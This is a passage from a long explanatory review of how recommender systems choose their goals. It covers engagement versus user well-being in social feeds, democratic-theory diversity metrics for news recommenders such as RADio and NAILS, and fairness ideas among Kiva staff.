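On the original feed she stays interested for five items and gains 1 from each. The more moreish feed gives her the same five good items, then an average of 0.75/0.25 = 3 more that she views on impulse. Each of these reduces her benefit by 1, so her total falls from 5 to 2. An A/B test that counts items viewed cannot distinguish this feed from the one that truly interests her, because use rises from five items to eight in both cases. If the operator keeps increasing moreishness, use climbs to ten items, where her net benefit is zero. Any further increase makes her quit, although the operator's figures improve until then.

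The operator in this model wants only to make the user happy, but fails because it assumes her behaviour shows what she prefers. A charity that ran a feed on the same assumption would also fail, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to fix the problem.

The model shows that more use doesn't always mean more benefit, but not how often the two differ. Moreish items may also be more enjoyable, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that some extra moreishness can then leave the user better off. They also assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. That is plausible for the crisps, but people can be wrong on reflection too. Someone who thinks she should spend her evenings reading about tax policy may be wrong to think an hour of comedy was a waste.

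### What "good for the user" could mean

One way to allow for mistakes is to use informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter over. A recommender could aim to satisfy revealed, stated or informed preferences, but why satisfying any of them is good for a person is a question for theories of well-being. The British philosopher Derek Parfit sorted these theories into three groups in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and little suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well if the person gets what she wants, and many of them count only informed desires. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

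| Standard | What an evaluator would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Revealed preference | What users do, once someone has decided which actions count |
| Stated preference | Users' answers about a random sample of posts |
| Informed preference | Users' judgments after they have reviewed what they saw and had time to think |
| Hedonism | Users' feelings, on and off the platform, over a long period |
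| Desire theory | What users want in their lives, and whether it came about |
| Objective list | The goods on the list, for example through tests of knowledge or records of time with friends |

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, suggest that a platform could get closer to informed preferences by showing a user a summary of her recommendations and use over the past month. After reflecting on it for a while, she would rate how well the month had matched her goals. Her rating would probably deserve more weight than a click, but it would cover the whole month, so the operator would still have to work out which posts had caused it.

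The standards can lead to different judgements of the same post. A woman who reads that a flood has destroyed a friend's house is sad, but glad she found out. For a hedonist, her sadness counts against the post, although the comfort she later gives her friend might outweigh it. Her stated preference counts in the post's favour, as does friendship on any list of goods that includes it.

Under desire theory, a survey can't settle whether a recommendation is good, because people can believe that they have what they want when they do not. Suppose a user wants to understand an election and spends an hour reading false posts about it. She may say in a survey that she is satisfied and well informed. Only a test of what she knows would show that she didn't get what she wanted.

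All of these theories require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which Kleinberg and colleagues represent by W. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* bases two possible rules for suggesting outings on this comparison. The first allows a suggestion only if the user's enjoyment of the outing is sufficiently likely to outweigh the burden of the journey. The second allows it only if the outing is unlikely to be much worse than her best alternative. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without the suggestion, the paper tests its rules on simulated travellers.

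Experiments on real platforms can estimate such differences on average, but for broad outcomes the differences are small. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop that included staff from seven platforms. They report that changes to ranking typically move measures of well-being by less than 0.05 SD within one to six months, too little for most tests to detect. They warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on well-being, because such experiments miss changes that reach everyone at once, such as publishers adapting what they write to the ranking. An operator that adopted well-being as its only criterion would seldom know whether a change had helped. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works", because reducing unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers is possible but raising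 their general well-being is hard.

### How operators changed their targets

In the cases that Stray and colleagues collected in 2021, operators usually changed a target after it had produced embarrassing results. They have rarely started from a theory of well-being. Early systems often recommended whatever people were most likely to click, which rewarded headlines that promised more than the article delivered. Yahoo and Facebook responded by taking into account dwell time, the time someone spends on a page before coming back. Facebook and the news app Flipboard later trained software on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but more users stayed in the long run.

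In 2017 and 2018 Facebook went further and modified several of its systems to favour "meaningful social interactions", an explicit stand-in for well-being. Stray and colleagues noted that no results were public, but some have since appeared in internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The change raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and people who had gone without it for six months.

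Stray and colleagues describe a common routine behind these changes. Designers notice a problem, build a way to detect it, usually from examples people have labelled, and adjust the ranking to produce less of it. One correction can cause the next problem. For example, a company that ranks by time spent instead of clicks gets less clickbait but perhaps more addiction. Designers also tend to address problems that they and their friends notice, so their moral views count for more than other people's.

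Operators have used surveys more since 2021. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop asked users about individual posts. Few people see such a question, so the platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported that predictions and real answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Users' answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. Platform staff often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a company can try out wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question that justifies a controversial decision to demote certain posts. A stated preference may then reflect what the company thinks users should want.

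Facebook now uses survey answers to rank Reels, its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. Of the videos that Facebook's older rules identified as matching a viewer's interests, viewers said only 48.3% did. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. The answer it predicts modestly raises or lowers a video's score in the larger ranking formula. In a test with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

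Here, what people said they wanted agreed with what kept them engaged, so the company did not have to choose between them. Other work at Meta makes its priority clearer. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compares three survey questions in 18 countries: whether a video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth her time, and how likely she was to return to the platform for more posts like it. The paper favours the third question because the answers to it best predicted who came back the next day. That is a sound reason if the goal is to keep users. But a viewer can correctly predict that she will return and still wish that she would not, so her prediction does not establish that the video was good for her. Asking whether it was worth her time comes closer to measuring that.

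X has stayed nearer to the old approach. It still targets engagement, but now predicts it with a much more powerful model. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the company published the code of a new system, built on technology from the language model Grok, on 20 January 2026. According to xAI's documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the system predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways and combines the predictions into a weighted score.

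Short tests can mislead even an operator that cares only about keeping its users. Facebook once removed several penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Outside researchers can also test a different target without a platform's cooperation. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X in the summer before the 2024 US presidential election. Affective polarisation is hostility towards the opposing party, rather than disagreement about policy. In the experiment, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds as they loaded.

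A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds for a week and added more of them to another group's feeds. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

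The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings about the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The experiment also does not show whether the effects of a week with an altered feed would last.

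In surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported feeling about five points less angry and four points less sad on a 100-point scale, but no calmer or more excited. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Visits, time spent, likes and reposts did not change significantly. People who saw fewer hostile posts did like and repost slightly less, so a larger study might find a small drop in both.

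In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's algorithm or a chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Neither affective polarisation nor subjective well-being changed significantly. But people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithm used X more and became more conservative on several issues, by around 0.1 SD. These results differ from those of Piccardi and colleagues but are compatible with them, because Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of posts they had reason to think harmful, while replacing an entire ranking changes many things at once. Together, the two experiments suggest that an operator worried about hostility would do better to target it directly than to return to a chronological feed.

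### Is it paternalistic to override clicks?

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her consent. A company seems to be doing this when it shows people fewer of the posts they click on because it thinks other posts would be better for them. Milli and colleagues note that economists traditionally give more weight to revealed preferences than to stated ones, because what people say may not predict what they do and may be an attempt to please the questioner. Someone who says in a survey that she wants science documentaries and then watches football has given up time for the football but nothing for her answer. And if designers' moral views already have too much influence, letting designers overrule clicks would increase it.

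The usual reply is that ranking by clicks also involves a judgment about what is good for people. Something has to be at the top of the feed, and the operator has to choose which behaviour should count, because behavioural data can't settle that. X gave a predicted reply many times the weight of a predicted like, and users had no part in that decision. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an operator that maximises use favours the user's impulsive preferences over their reflective ones whenever the two conflict. Such an operator has adopted engagement as a default criterion, much as recommender researchers adopted accuracy.

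The feed influences clicks too. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off. An operator that later treated those follows as the users' own preferences would partly be measuring the effects of its earlier ranking.

A chronological feed isn't neutral, because it favours whoever posts most often. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram tried chronological feeds in 2020, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The platforms' normal rankings had been filtering some of it out.

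This reply shows that following clicks is not neutral, but it does not justify every alternative. Ranking posts by what a user says she wants, or by what she endorses after reviewing a month of her own use, relies on her judgment and is hard to call paternalistic. Using informed preferences is riskier when the operator has to guess them, because it can easily attribute its own opinions to a better-informed version of the user. The charge of paternalism is most serious when an operator applies an objective list to people who reject what is on it.

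Demoting hostile posts may be paternalistic when the aim is to spare readers anger they did not ask for. Protecting democracy also benefits other people, and whether that benefit outweighs what readers want is a separate question. Consent matters too. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part in an experiment, yet 74% noticed no effect on their feeds. If a platform made the same change without announcing it, many users might not notice, so a lack of complaints would not show that they agreed to it.

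Letting people choose their own ranking would answer much of the objection, and European rules already require the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. But on most platforms, according to Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few percent of users use any controls other than choosing whom to follow. The default therefore matters a lot. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of users turned on a setting that hid the number of likes when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. An operator that inferred people's preferences from this behaviour would reach very different conclusions depending on which default it had chosen.

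## News recommendation: criteria from theories of democracy and public mandates

A news publisher that stops ranking by clicks needs another standard for its recommender. People expect journalism to serve democracy, so the publisher can ask whether its recommender does so too. But political theorists disagree about what role citizens should play in a democracy, and therefore about which news citizens need.

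Natali Helberger's *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019) builds on that disagreement. It starts from two jobs that the media have in a democracy: informing citizens, and providing a forum where people meet ideas other than their own. Recommenders are tools for these jobs, so Helberger argues that people should judge them by the same theories they use to judge the media. The two jobs can conflict, because articles tailored to each reader may inform everyone better but leave people with less in common to discuss.

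### Four views of democracy

On the liberal view, people should be free to run their own lives, and nobody should gather too much power. A citizen's main political task is to vote, so she needs to hear about serious problems and, near an election, what the parties offer. Otherwise, she is free to read only about celebrities and cats. A liberal recommender closely matches news to her interests, lets her change how it works and protects her privacy.

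On the participatory view, citizens take an active part in politics and put the common good before their own preferences. A publisher should therefore show them what they ought to know, represent the main opinions in society fairly, and write in styles that engage different groups. Its recommender might nudge someone who reads only sport towards some political news.

The deliberative view adds the idea that people form and revise their opinions by arguing with others on equal terms. Readers therefore need to see opposing arguments presented calmly, and a popular opinion deserves no more space than an unpopular one. Personalisation can help, because software with information about a reader's beliefs can search for arguments that are new to her.

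Helberger only sketches the critical view. Its supporters object that polite, rational debate favours people who already have power. They would give prominence to marginalised groups and welcome emotional or provocative writing.

Each view leads to a different judgement of the "filter bubble", in which a reader sees only what fits her interests and opinions. A liberal may see it as a way for experts to deepen their expertise. Someone who holds the participatory view will worry that readers never learn of other people's concerns, though a bubble can also help marginalised people gain the courage to speak out. The bubble is a direct threat on the deliberative view. Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for democratic recommenders.

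### Five measures

In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), including Helberger, then tried to turn these views into metrics. They objected that the usual diversity metrics are made for any kind of item, including films and online dating, and have no connection to the purpose of the media. They proposed five measures.

Calibration is how closely recommendations match what the user has read before. They can match it in topic or in complexity, since a reader may want demanding articles about politics but simple ones about medicine.

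Fragmentation measures how little users' recommendations overlap. It compares news stories, meaning groups of articles about the same event, so two people who read different reports of one strike still count as having seen the same story. A score of 0 means all users see the same stories, and 1 means they have none in common.

Activation measures how emotional the recommended articles are compared with all the articles available. It is based on the rough assumption that emotional writing moves people to act. The team acknowledges that anger leads some people to act and others to withdraw.

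The representation metric concerns how the recommendations divide attention between opinions, while the alternative voices metric concerns who holds those opinions, in particular whether they belong to a minority. Suppose the available articles mention minority members 100 times and other people 400 times, and the recommended articles contain 20 and 40 of those mentions. The recommendations then include 20% of the minority mentions and 10% of the others, so the alternative voices score is 20%/10% = 2. A score of 1 would mean that they included the same share of each group's mentions.

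The table shows what each view implies. A dash means that the paper sets no target.

| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration to the user's topics | Close match | Looser match | – | – |
| Calibration to the user's level | Close match | Close match | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
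| Representation of opinions | – | In proportion to their prevalence | Equal | Rarest opinions get the most space |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

Some entries are open to question. In the paper's text, fragmentation should be low on the critical view because readers need a shared picture of who holds power, but its summary table leaves that cell blank. Liberals have no reason to pursue high fragmentation itself, which is a side effect of letting people specialise, and they would not object if everyone happened to like the same stories. Calibration relies on reading history, so it has the weaknesses of revealed preferences.

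The participatory model aims for recommendations that reflect the mix of opinions in society, but the representation measure compares them with the mix in the available articles. If a newsroom never reports an opinion that a third of the country holds, a recommender can still get a perfect score by reproducing the newsroom's mix exactly. Vrijenhoek and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

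### One formula for all five

The original measures used different scales, and only fragmentation took the order of the articles into account. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt all five on one formula. Each measure compares two distributions, each a set of shares that add up to 100%. One describes the recommendations. The other describes the user's history for calibration, another user's recommendations for fragmentation, and the available articles for the other three measures.

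The formula is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is:

H(P) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If articles are split evenly between two viewpoints, the entropy is 1 bit, because nobody can guess which viewpoint the next article will express. If they all express one viewpoint, it is 0. For two distributions P and Q whose average is M, the divergence is:

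JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

Suppose the available articles are split 50/50 between viewpoints A and B, and a user's recommendations are split 80/20. The average of the two splits is 65/35, which has an entropy of 0.934 bits. The splits themselves have entropies of 1 and 0.722, which average 0.861. The divergence is 0.934 − 0.861, or about 0.073 bits. *RADio* uses the square root, here 0.27, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

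The score weights articles by their position in the list. The first article counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. If a user gets ten recommendations, eight for A and two for B, the score depends heavily on where the two B articles appear.

| Position of the two B articles | B's weighted share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Order ignored | 20% | 0.27 |
| First and second | 51% | 0.01 |
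| Ninth and tenth | 7% | 0.42 |

With B's articles on top, the list counts as almost perfectly balanced even though four fifths of its articles argue for A. That is reasonable if readers rarely look past the first few items, which is why Vrijenhoek and colleagues chose such steep weights. It would be misleading for a newsletter that people read to the end.

None of these scores shows whether the recommendations are good. In the example, proportional, equal and inverse representation all had the same target because the available articles were split evenly. Their targets differ when the supply is uneven. Suppose 80% of the available articles express viewpoint A and 20% express B, and the recommendations, ignoring order, have the same split.

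| Target | Share of A and B | Distance of the recommendations from it |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory (proportional) | 80/20 | 0 |
| Deliberative (equal) | 50/50 | 0.27 |
| Critical (inverse) | 20/80 | 0.53 |

The same recommendations are perfect, mediocre or poor depending on the target, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one target to another.

The 2020 paper handled this by changing the target for each view of democracy. *RADio* measures the distance from the supply and treats a high score as the goal under the critical view. The score doesn't show the direction of the difference. If the supply is 80% viewpoint A and 20% viewpoint B, recommendations that drop B score about 0.33, while recommendations that raise it to half score 0.27. A publisher that wanted to amplify the minority viewpoint and chose the recommender with the highest score would pick the one that dropped it. *D-RDW*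 (2025), which presents a news recommender designed for diversity, avoids part of the problem by setting target values for its measures and ranking algorithms against those targets.

### What the measures found in Microsoft's news data

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried *RADio* on activity records from a million users of Microsoft's MSN News in October and November 2019. They compared two simple rules, showing the most-clicked articles first and picking articles at random, with four recommenders that use neural networks to predict clicks.

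| Measure | Four neural recommenders | Most-clicked first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the user's topics | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Distance from the user's level | 0.35–0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Fragmentation | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Activation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Alternative voices | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

As expected, the neural recommenders followed users' topics more closely than the simple rules did. On the other measures, they scored about the same as each other and the most-clicked rule, so the results would give a publisher little help in choosing among them. The paper suggests that the neural recommenders would suit a public broadcaster with participatory values because their fragmentation is low. But their score of 0.88 is low only in comparison with 0.94, and no theory of democracy specifies how much overlap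 between readers is enough.

The test was also limited because each algorithm could only reorder the articles that MSN had chosen to show a user on a particular visit. This probably explains why even the most-clicked rule, which ignores personal taste, had a fragmentation of 0.89. Without the rank weights and a cut-off, three of the measures would have been zero, because the recommendations and the supply were the same set of articles.

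The software analysed the articles even more crudely. It measured representation by looking for the names of politicians and parties, although an article can mention a party to attack it. It counted someone as a "minority voice" if it could not link the name to a Wikipedia page. This rule would include an unknown bank manager and exclude a famous campaigner for minority rights. The software also treated every pair of parties as equally far apart, so replacing one left-wing party with another counted as much as replacing it with a far-right party. Vrijenhoek and colleagues admit that they could not check how accurate this analysis was because they had no correct labels to compare it with.

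The scores for representation and alternative voices are therefore weak evidence about viewpoints, however exact the formula is. Fragmentation has a similar weakness, because it depends on software that groups articles into stories. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (2023) deals only with that step. In an extended version of their paper, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) cite some encouraging evidence from a study of online conversations by Hada and others. In that study, fragmentation and representation together showed differences between a debate about immigration and a tamer one about daylight saving time.

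Better labels would need better data, but collecting it can put readers' privacy at risk. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) points out that privacy may matter more than diversity when the data would describe in detail what marginalised groups read.

### The RecSys Challenge 2024

A Danish newspaper, Ekstra Bladet, supplied data for a contest that came closer to a publisher's real decision. As Kruse, Polignano and colleagues (2024) describe in *RecSys Challenge 2024*, 145 teams received records of more than a million readers and about 38 million page views from six weeks in 2023. The teams had to rank the articles a reader had seen on one visit by how likely she was to click on each. The main score, AUC, is the chance that an article she clicked ranks above one she did not, so random guessing gets about 50%.

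The organisers also tested what kind of news each system would spread. They simulated 200,000 visits in which every reader could see the same 250 new articles, and examined the five that each system ranked highest.

| System | AUC | News | Entertainment | Sport | Share of the 250 articles that anyone saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| :D (first place) | 89.2% | 41.6% | 4.5% | 15.3% | 63.2% |
| BlackPearl (second) | 88.2% | 4.2% | 36.4% | 1.9% | 32.0% |
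| Tom3TK (third) | 87.1% | 10.6% | 22.3% | 25.3% | 61.2% |
| Most-clicked articles for everyone | 59.7% | 20.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 2.0% |

The top two systems were about one point apart in accuracy, but one recommended ten times as much news as the other. An editor who chose between them by accuracy alone would have unintentionally changed the character of the newspaper.

Some of the data also revealed how popular an article would become, which a live system could not know. Without this information, the winner's AUC fell from 88.6% to 77.0%, while the runner-up's fell only from 88.2% to 82.2%. The teams ran these checks differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that the winner would do better than the runner-up on a real website.

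The contest reported generic beyond-accuracy metrics rather than the five measures, and such metrics can be misleading. The highest diversity score, 0.84, went to the rule that gave every reader the same five popular articles, while the winner scored 0.77. The five articles differed a lot from each other. Giving every reader the same articles may be welcome on the participatory view, but it is a failure on the liberal view.

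Kruse and colleagues do not say which system's mix was better. They write that a publisher would first have to set goals that express its editorial values, and that many effects on society appear only after people have used a system for a long time.

### Steering a recommender towards a target

A publisher that has chosen a goal can build it into the ranking. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software that lets editors, for instance, require equal numbers of mentions for two parties. Its algorithm based on the participatory view gives all users a shared set of key issues, and its algorithm based on the deliberative view gives different viewpoints equal exposure.

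A simpler method adjusts a recommender that already exists. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) present it in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, and call it NAILS. It multiplies each article's score by a ratio:

new score = old score × (target share of the article's category ÷ its current share)

The software then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 for each user. If a recommender gives news 10% of the total exposure and sport 40%, and the editors want 20% for each, the software doubles the score of every news article and halves that of every sports article. A sports fan will still see more sport than other readers because the adjustment starts from her own scores. Another setting controls the strength of the adjustment.

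Kruse and colleagues tested this on the Ekstra Bladet data with two targets. One was the mix of categories in article lists compiled by editors, and the other gave every category an equal share. They compared NAILS with CaliRec, an older method that builds each list one article at a time to match a target. The table shows the average distance between a reader's top ten and the target, measured by a related divergence with no upper limit. Lower values mean a closer match.

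| Target | No adjustment | NAILS at its best | CaliRec at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' mix | 3.80 | 3.42 | 0.50 |
| Equal shares | 4.87 | 3.16 | 0.03 |

For individual readers, CaliRec came far closer to the editors' mix. A version of NAILS that draws articles at random in proportion to their scores reached 2.03, but it scored 2.06 with no adjustment, so nearly all of the gain came from the random draw. Across all readers' lists combined, however, NAILS matched the editors' mix better than CaliRec.

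Which of these results matters depends on the goal. If half of all readers saw only left-wing articles and the other half saw only right-wing ones, the recommendations would be balanced overall. Vrijenhoek and colleagues wrote in 2020 that balance across all recommendations is enough. That is hard to reconcile with the deliberative view that each reader should encounter the other side's arguments.

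Adjusting recommendations towards the editors' mix of categories slightly improved the prediction of clicks, while adjusting them towards equal shares generally made it worse. The improvement is good news for publishers, but it is little evidence that the recommendations serve democracy. The "editorial" target came from counting what editors had already published, so it amounts to their revealed preference. It also concerned categories such as crime and sport, and a newspaper can match those proportions while leaving out half the political spectrum.

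### The BBC and other public broadcasters

A commercial newspaper can choose its mission, but a public broadcaster already has one. The BBC's Royal Charter requires it to serve all audiences with impartial, high-quality and distinctive output that informs, educates and entertains. Someone who thinks the BBC's recommender neglects education can therefore appeal to this public duty, without first having to persuade managers to care about education.

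The mandate specifies who sets the values more clearly than how to measure them. Vrijenhoek and colleagues quote BBC staff who say the broadcaster still needs metrics for the standards in its editorial guidelines. Staff at ZDF, a German public broadcaster, similarly found public values harder to evaluate than performance on the usual machine learning measures.

The duties also leave room for disagreement. An evening of excellent comedies entertains a viewer without informing them, and the mission includes no rule for weighing entertainment against information. A recommender could try to be impartial by giving parties equal space, which is the deliberative target, or by giving them space in proportion to their support, which is the participatory one. Helberger thinks that a deliberative recommender could suit public service media, and that they might even use a critical one, which she considers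 unlikely to develop under normal market conditions.

*Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) recommends that all news outlets pursue public values that fit their mission, but it finds no fruitful way to apply existing broadcasting rules to news recommenders.

### Who chooses the theory?

A publisher without a public mandate has to choose which view of democracy its recommender should serve. Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave this choice to media companies, in discussion with their editors, because they consider no view of democracy inherently better than another. People who hold one of these views would disagree. For example, someone who believes that democracy depends on citizens hearing each other's arguments thinks that a recommender built only around personal taste serves democracy badly, even if the company has chosen a different view.

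The theories also have implications for who should decide. On the liberal view, readers should be able to choose how a recommender works, and Helberger is suspicious of preselected recommendations that readers cannot understand or influence. On the participatory view, the community should be able to hold the media to account, so publishers need to explain the editorial logic behind their recommendations, including their choice of the participatory view itself.

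For fragmentation and activation, at least one theory of democracy favours a high score and another a low one. A company could therefore measure its existing recommender, pick the theory that best fits the results and claim to have held it all along. Vrijenhoek and colleagues remark that most current recommenders follow the liberal model "inadvertently". Even that may be generous, since a system that tracks people to raise clicks, without giving them control, lacks the privacy and autonomy that liberals care about. A publisher that states its targets before it measures anything, and publishes them, is harder to accuse of choosing a theory to suit its software.

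Engineers make some of the choices without meaning to. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues compared users' histories with their recommendations by broad category, such as sport, the average distance was about 0.6. When they used subcategories, such as American football and baseball, it rose to about 0.8. A fixed limit of 0.7 would therefore have passed the same recommendations under one set of categories and failed them under the other.

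The list of theories is also open to dispute. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that research on news recommenders draws mostly on liberal and deliberative ideas and often ignores agonism, the view that political conflict is permanent and that democracy should give it a legitimate outlet. Liberal and deliberative theorists ask how to resolve disagreements rationally, while an agonist might want a recommender to keep showing readers those disagreements. None of the five measures directly records whether readers see positions that really conflict.

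A local paper and a national broadcaster may reasonably judge their recommenders by different criteria, but each should justify its choice to its readers. Michiels, Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2025), in *NORMalize 2025*, hold that normative thinking leads to claims about a particular system in its setting, rather than to general design standards.

### The case for a shared front page

A publisher might also choose not to personalise the news, an option raised at the workshop Starke and colleagues describe. The five measures make it easier to compare a shared page with personalised ones. For example, fragmentation is zero if everyone sees the same page. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) describes earlier work showing that one curated set of articles for all users can maximise the variety each user sees while minimising the differences between users. Editors can also check a shared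 page for balance before it appears, which they cannot do for a million personalised ones. A shared page also doesn't require recording what anyone reads.

How much the drawbacks of the shared page matter again depends on the view of democracy. It fits the liberal view worst because it isn't tailored to individual interests, though Helberger notes that liberals could accept it as the place for essential information, with a recommender as an optional extra. On the participatory view, people should ideally see the same topics but not necessarily the same articles, so that a newcomer to a subject gets a simpler explanation than an expert does. A single page cannot offer this, nor can it present each reader with the particular argument that would challenge them, which is the main deliberative reason to personalise.

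A mixed design resolves much of this. Editors could choose the topics everyone sees, and software could choose which article on each topic to show, or suggest background from the archive. Helberger mentions a version in which the front page provides the diverse selection and the recommender offers further reading.

Studies with real users are still rare, as Heitz and colleagues note, so it is largely unknown whether any of these designs leaves citizens better informed. The shared page would almost certainly do worse than a personal one if judged by clicks. In the Danish data, showing everyone the most-clicked articles had an AUC of about 60%, compared with 89% for the winner. A fairer trial would give some readers the shared page and others a personal one for several months, then ask both groups what they know about the issues of the day and whether they can state the other side's case.

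## Kiva and music streaming: criteria drawn from interviews

Some researchers have asked the people involved in small-loan and music recommenders what they would call fair. Those who build these systems have less theory to start from than news publishers, who can consult theories of democracy about what their readers need.

Kiva is an American non-profit whose website lets people lend money, most often $25 at a time, to borrowers whom banks tend to neglect. By early 2026, its loans totalled $2.4 billion and had gone to six million borrowers in 79 countries, according to *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026). The lenders are the users, because they receive the recommendations. The item providers are the borrowers and Kiva's lending partners, local organisations that help with applications and repayments.

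Smith, Buhayh and colleagues interviewed 23 Kiva employees from nine teams in five countries for *The Many Faces of Fairness* (2023). One employee explained that Kiva likes to list slightly more loans than its lenders can fund. Some requests therefore fail, and the order in which lenders see them partly determines which ones.

### Four ideas of fairness among Kiva's staff

Kiva's head of data science, a co-author of the study, suggested the first interviewees, and others joined by referral. The researchers asked them about their jobs, how they applied fairness in their work and what made that difficult. The interviews continued until the researchers had covered every team that deals with recommendations and had reached saturation, the point where further interviews add no new themes.

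They then labelled passages in the transcripts and tried to group the labels by stakeholder, but this didn't work because one idea of fairness often concerned several groups of people. Instead, they grouped the passages by the reasoning in them, using four classes of fairness from machine learning research, each with roots in Western moral philosophy. The remaining passages mostly described conflicts between the classes, so the researchers analysed those separately.

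| Idea of fairness | Philosophical root | What it means at Kiva | What the site would show first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence-based, by benefit | Utilitarianism | Do as much good as possible for borrowers | High-impact loans |
| Consequence-based, by cost | Utilitarianism | Protect lenders from losses | Low-risk loans |
| Contract-based | Social contract theory | Give everyone an equal opportunity to borrow | Underfunded or high-risk loans |
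| Character-based | Virtue ethics | Let lenders judge who deserves a loan | Loans that are popular with lenders |
| Duty-based | Kant's ethics | Meet Kiva's obligations to everyone involved | Depends on which duties come first |

The philosophical labels fit some answers better than others. Aristotle asked what a person of good character would do, whereas the employees described lenders deciding whether a borrower seems worthy. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that they and Kiva are based in the United States, which probably made Western ideas more prominent. There is stronger evidence for the practical disagreement than for the labels, because the ideas lead to different rankings of the same loans.

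### Where the ideas conflict

Kiva scores a loan's likely impact using factors such as the loan type, the country's poverty level and the lending partner's record. Its internal research found that many high-impact loans may also be high-risk, so ranking loans by impact could cost lenders money.

One employee called this conflict a fallacy, because a lender who gets her money back can lend it again. The strength of this argument depends on how much lenders re-lend. Suppose borrowers repay a share r of what they borrow and lenders re-lend all of it. The original $25 then finances 25/(1 − r) dollars of loans in the long run. This is about $694 at Kiva's reported repayment rate of 96.4%, but only $250 at 90%, so a risky loan would have to do almost three times as much good per dollar to make up the difference. If lenders re-lend only half of what they get back, the totals are $48 and $45, and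 the extra risk hardly matters.

Equal opportunity also conflicts with lenders' own judgments. Employees said that lenders prefer to fund women, that loans in eastern Europe and parts of Asia fill more slowly than those in Africa, and that some people won't lend to a beauty salon. A recommender that learns from these choices may reinforce them. But if Kiva promotes less popular loans too heavily, lenders may leave. Lenders who lose money on a risky loan that Kiva recommended might also feel betrayed.

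One employee wondered whether promoting neglected borrowers would amount to "playing God". Another rejected the idea that the market alone decides who gets funded, since Kiva sets the rules for listing loans and wrote the algorithm that ranks them. Leaving the ranking to users' past choices is itself a decision by the operator, as it is with social media feeds.

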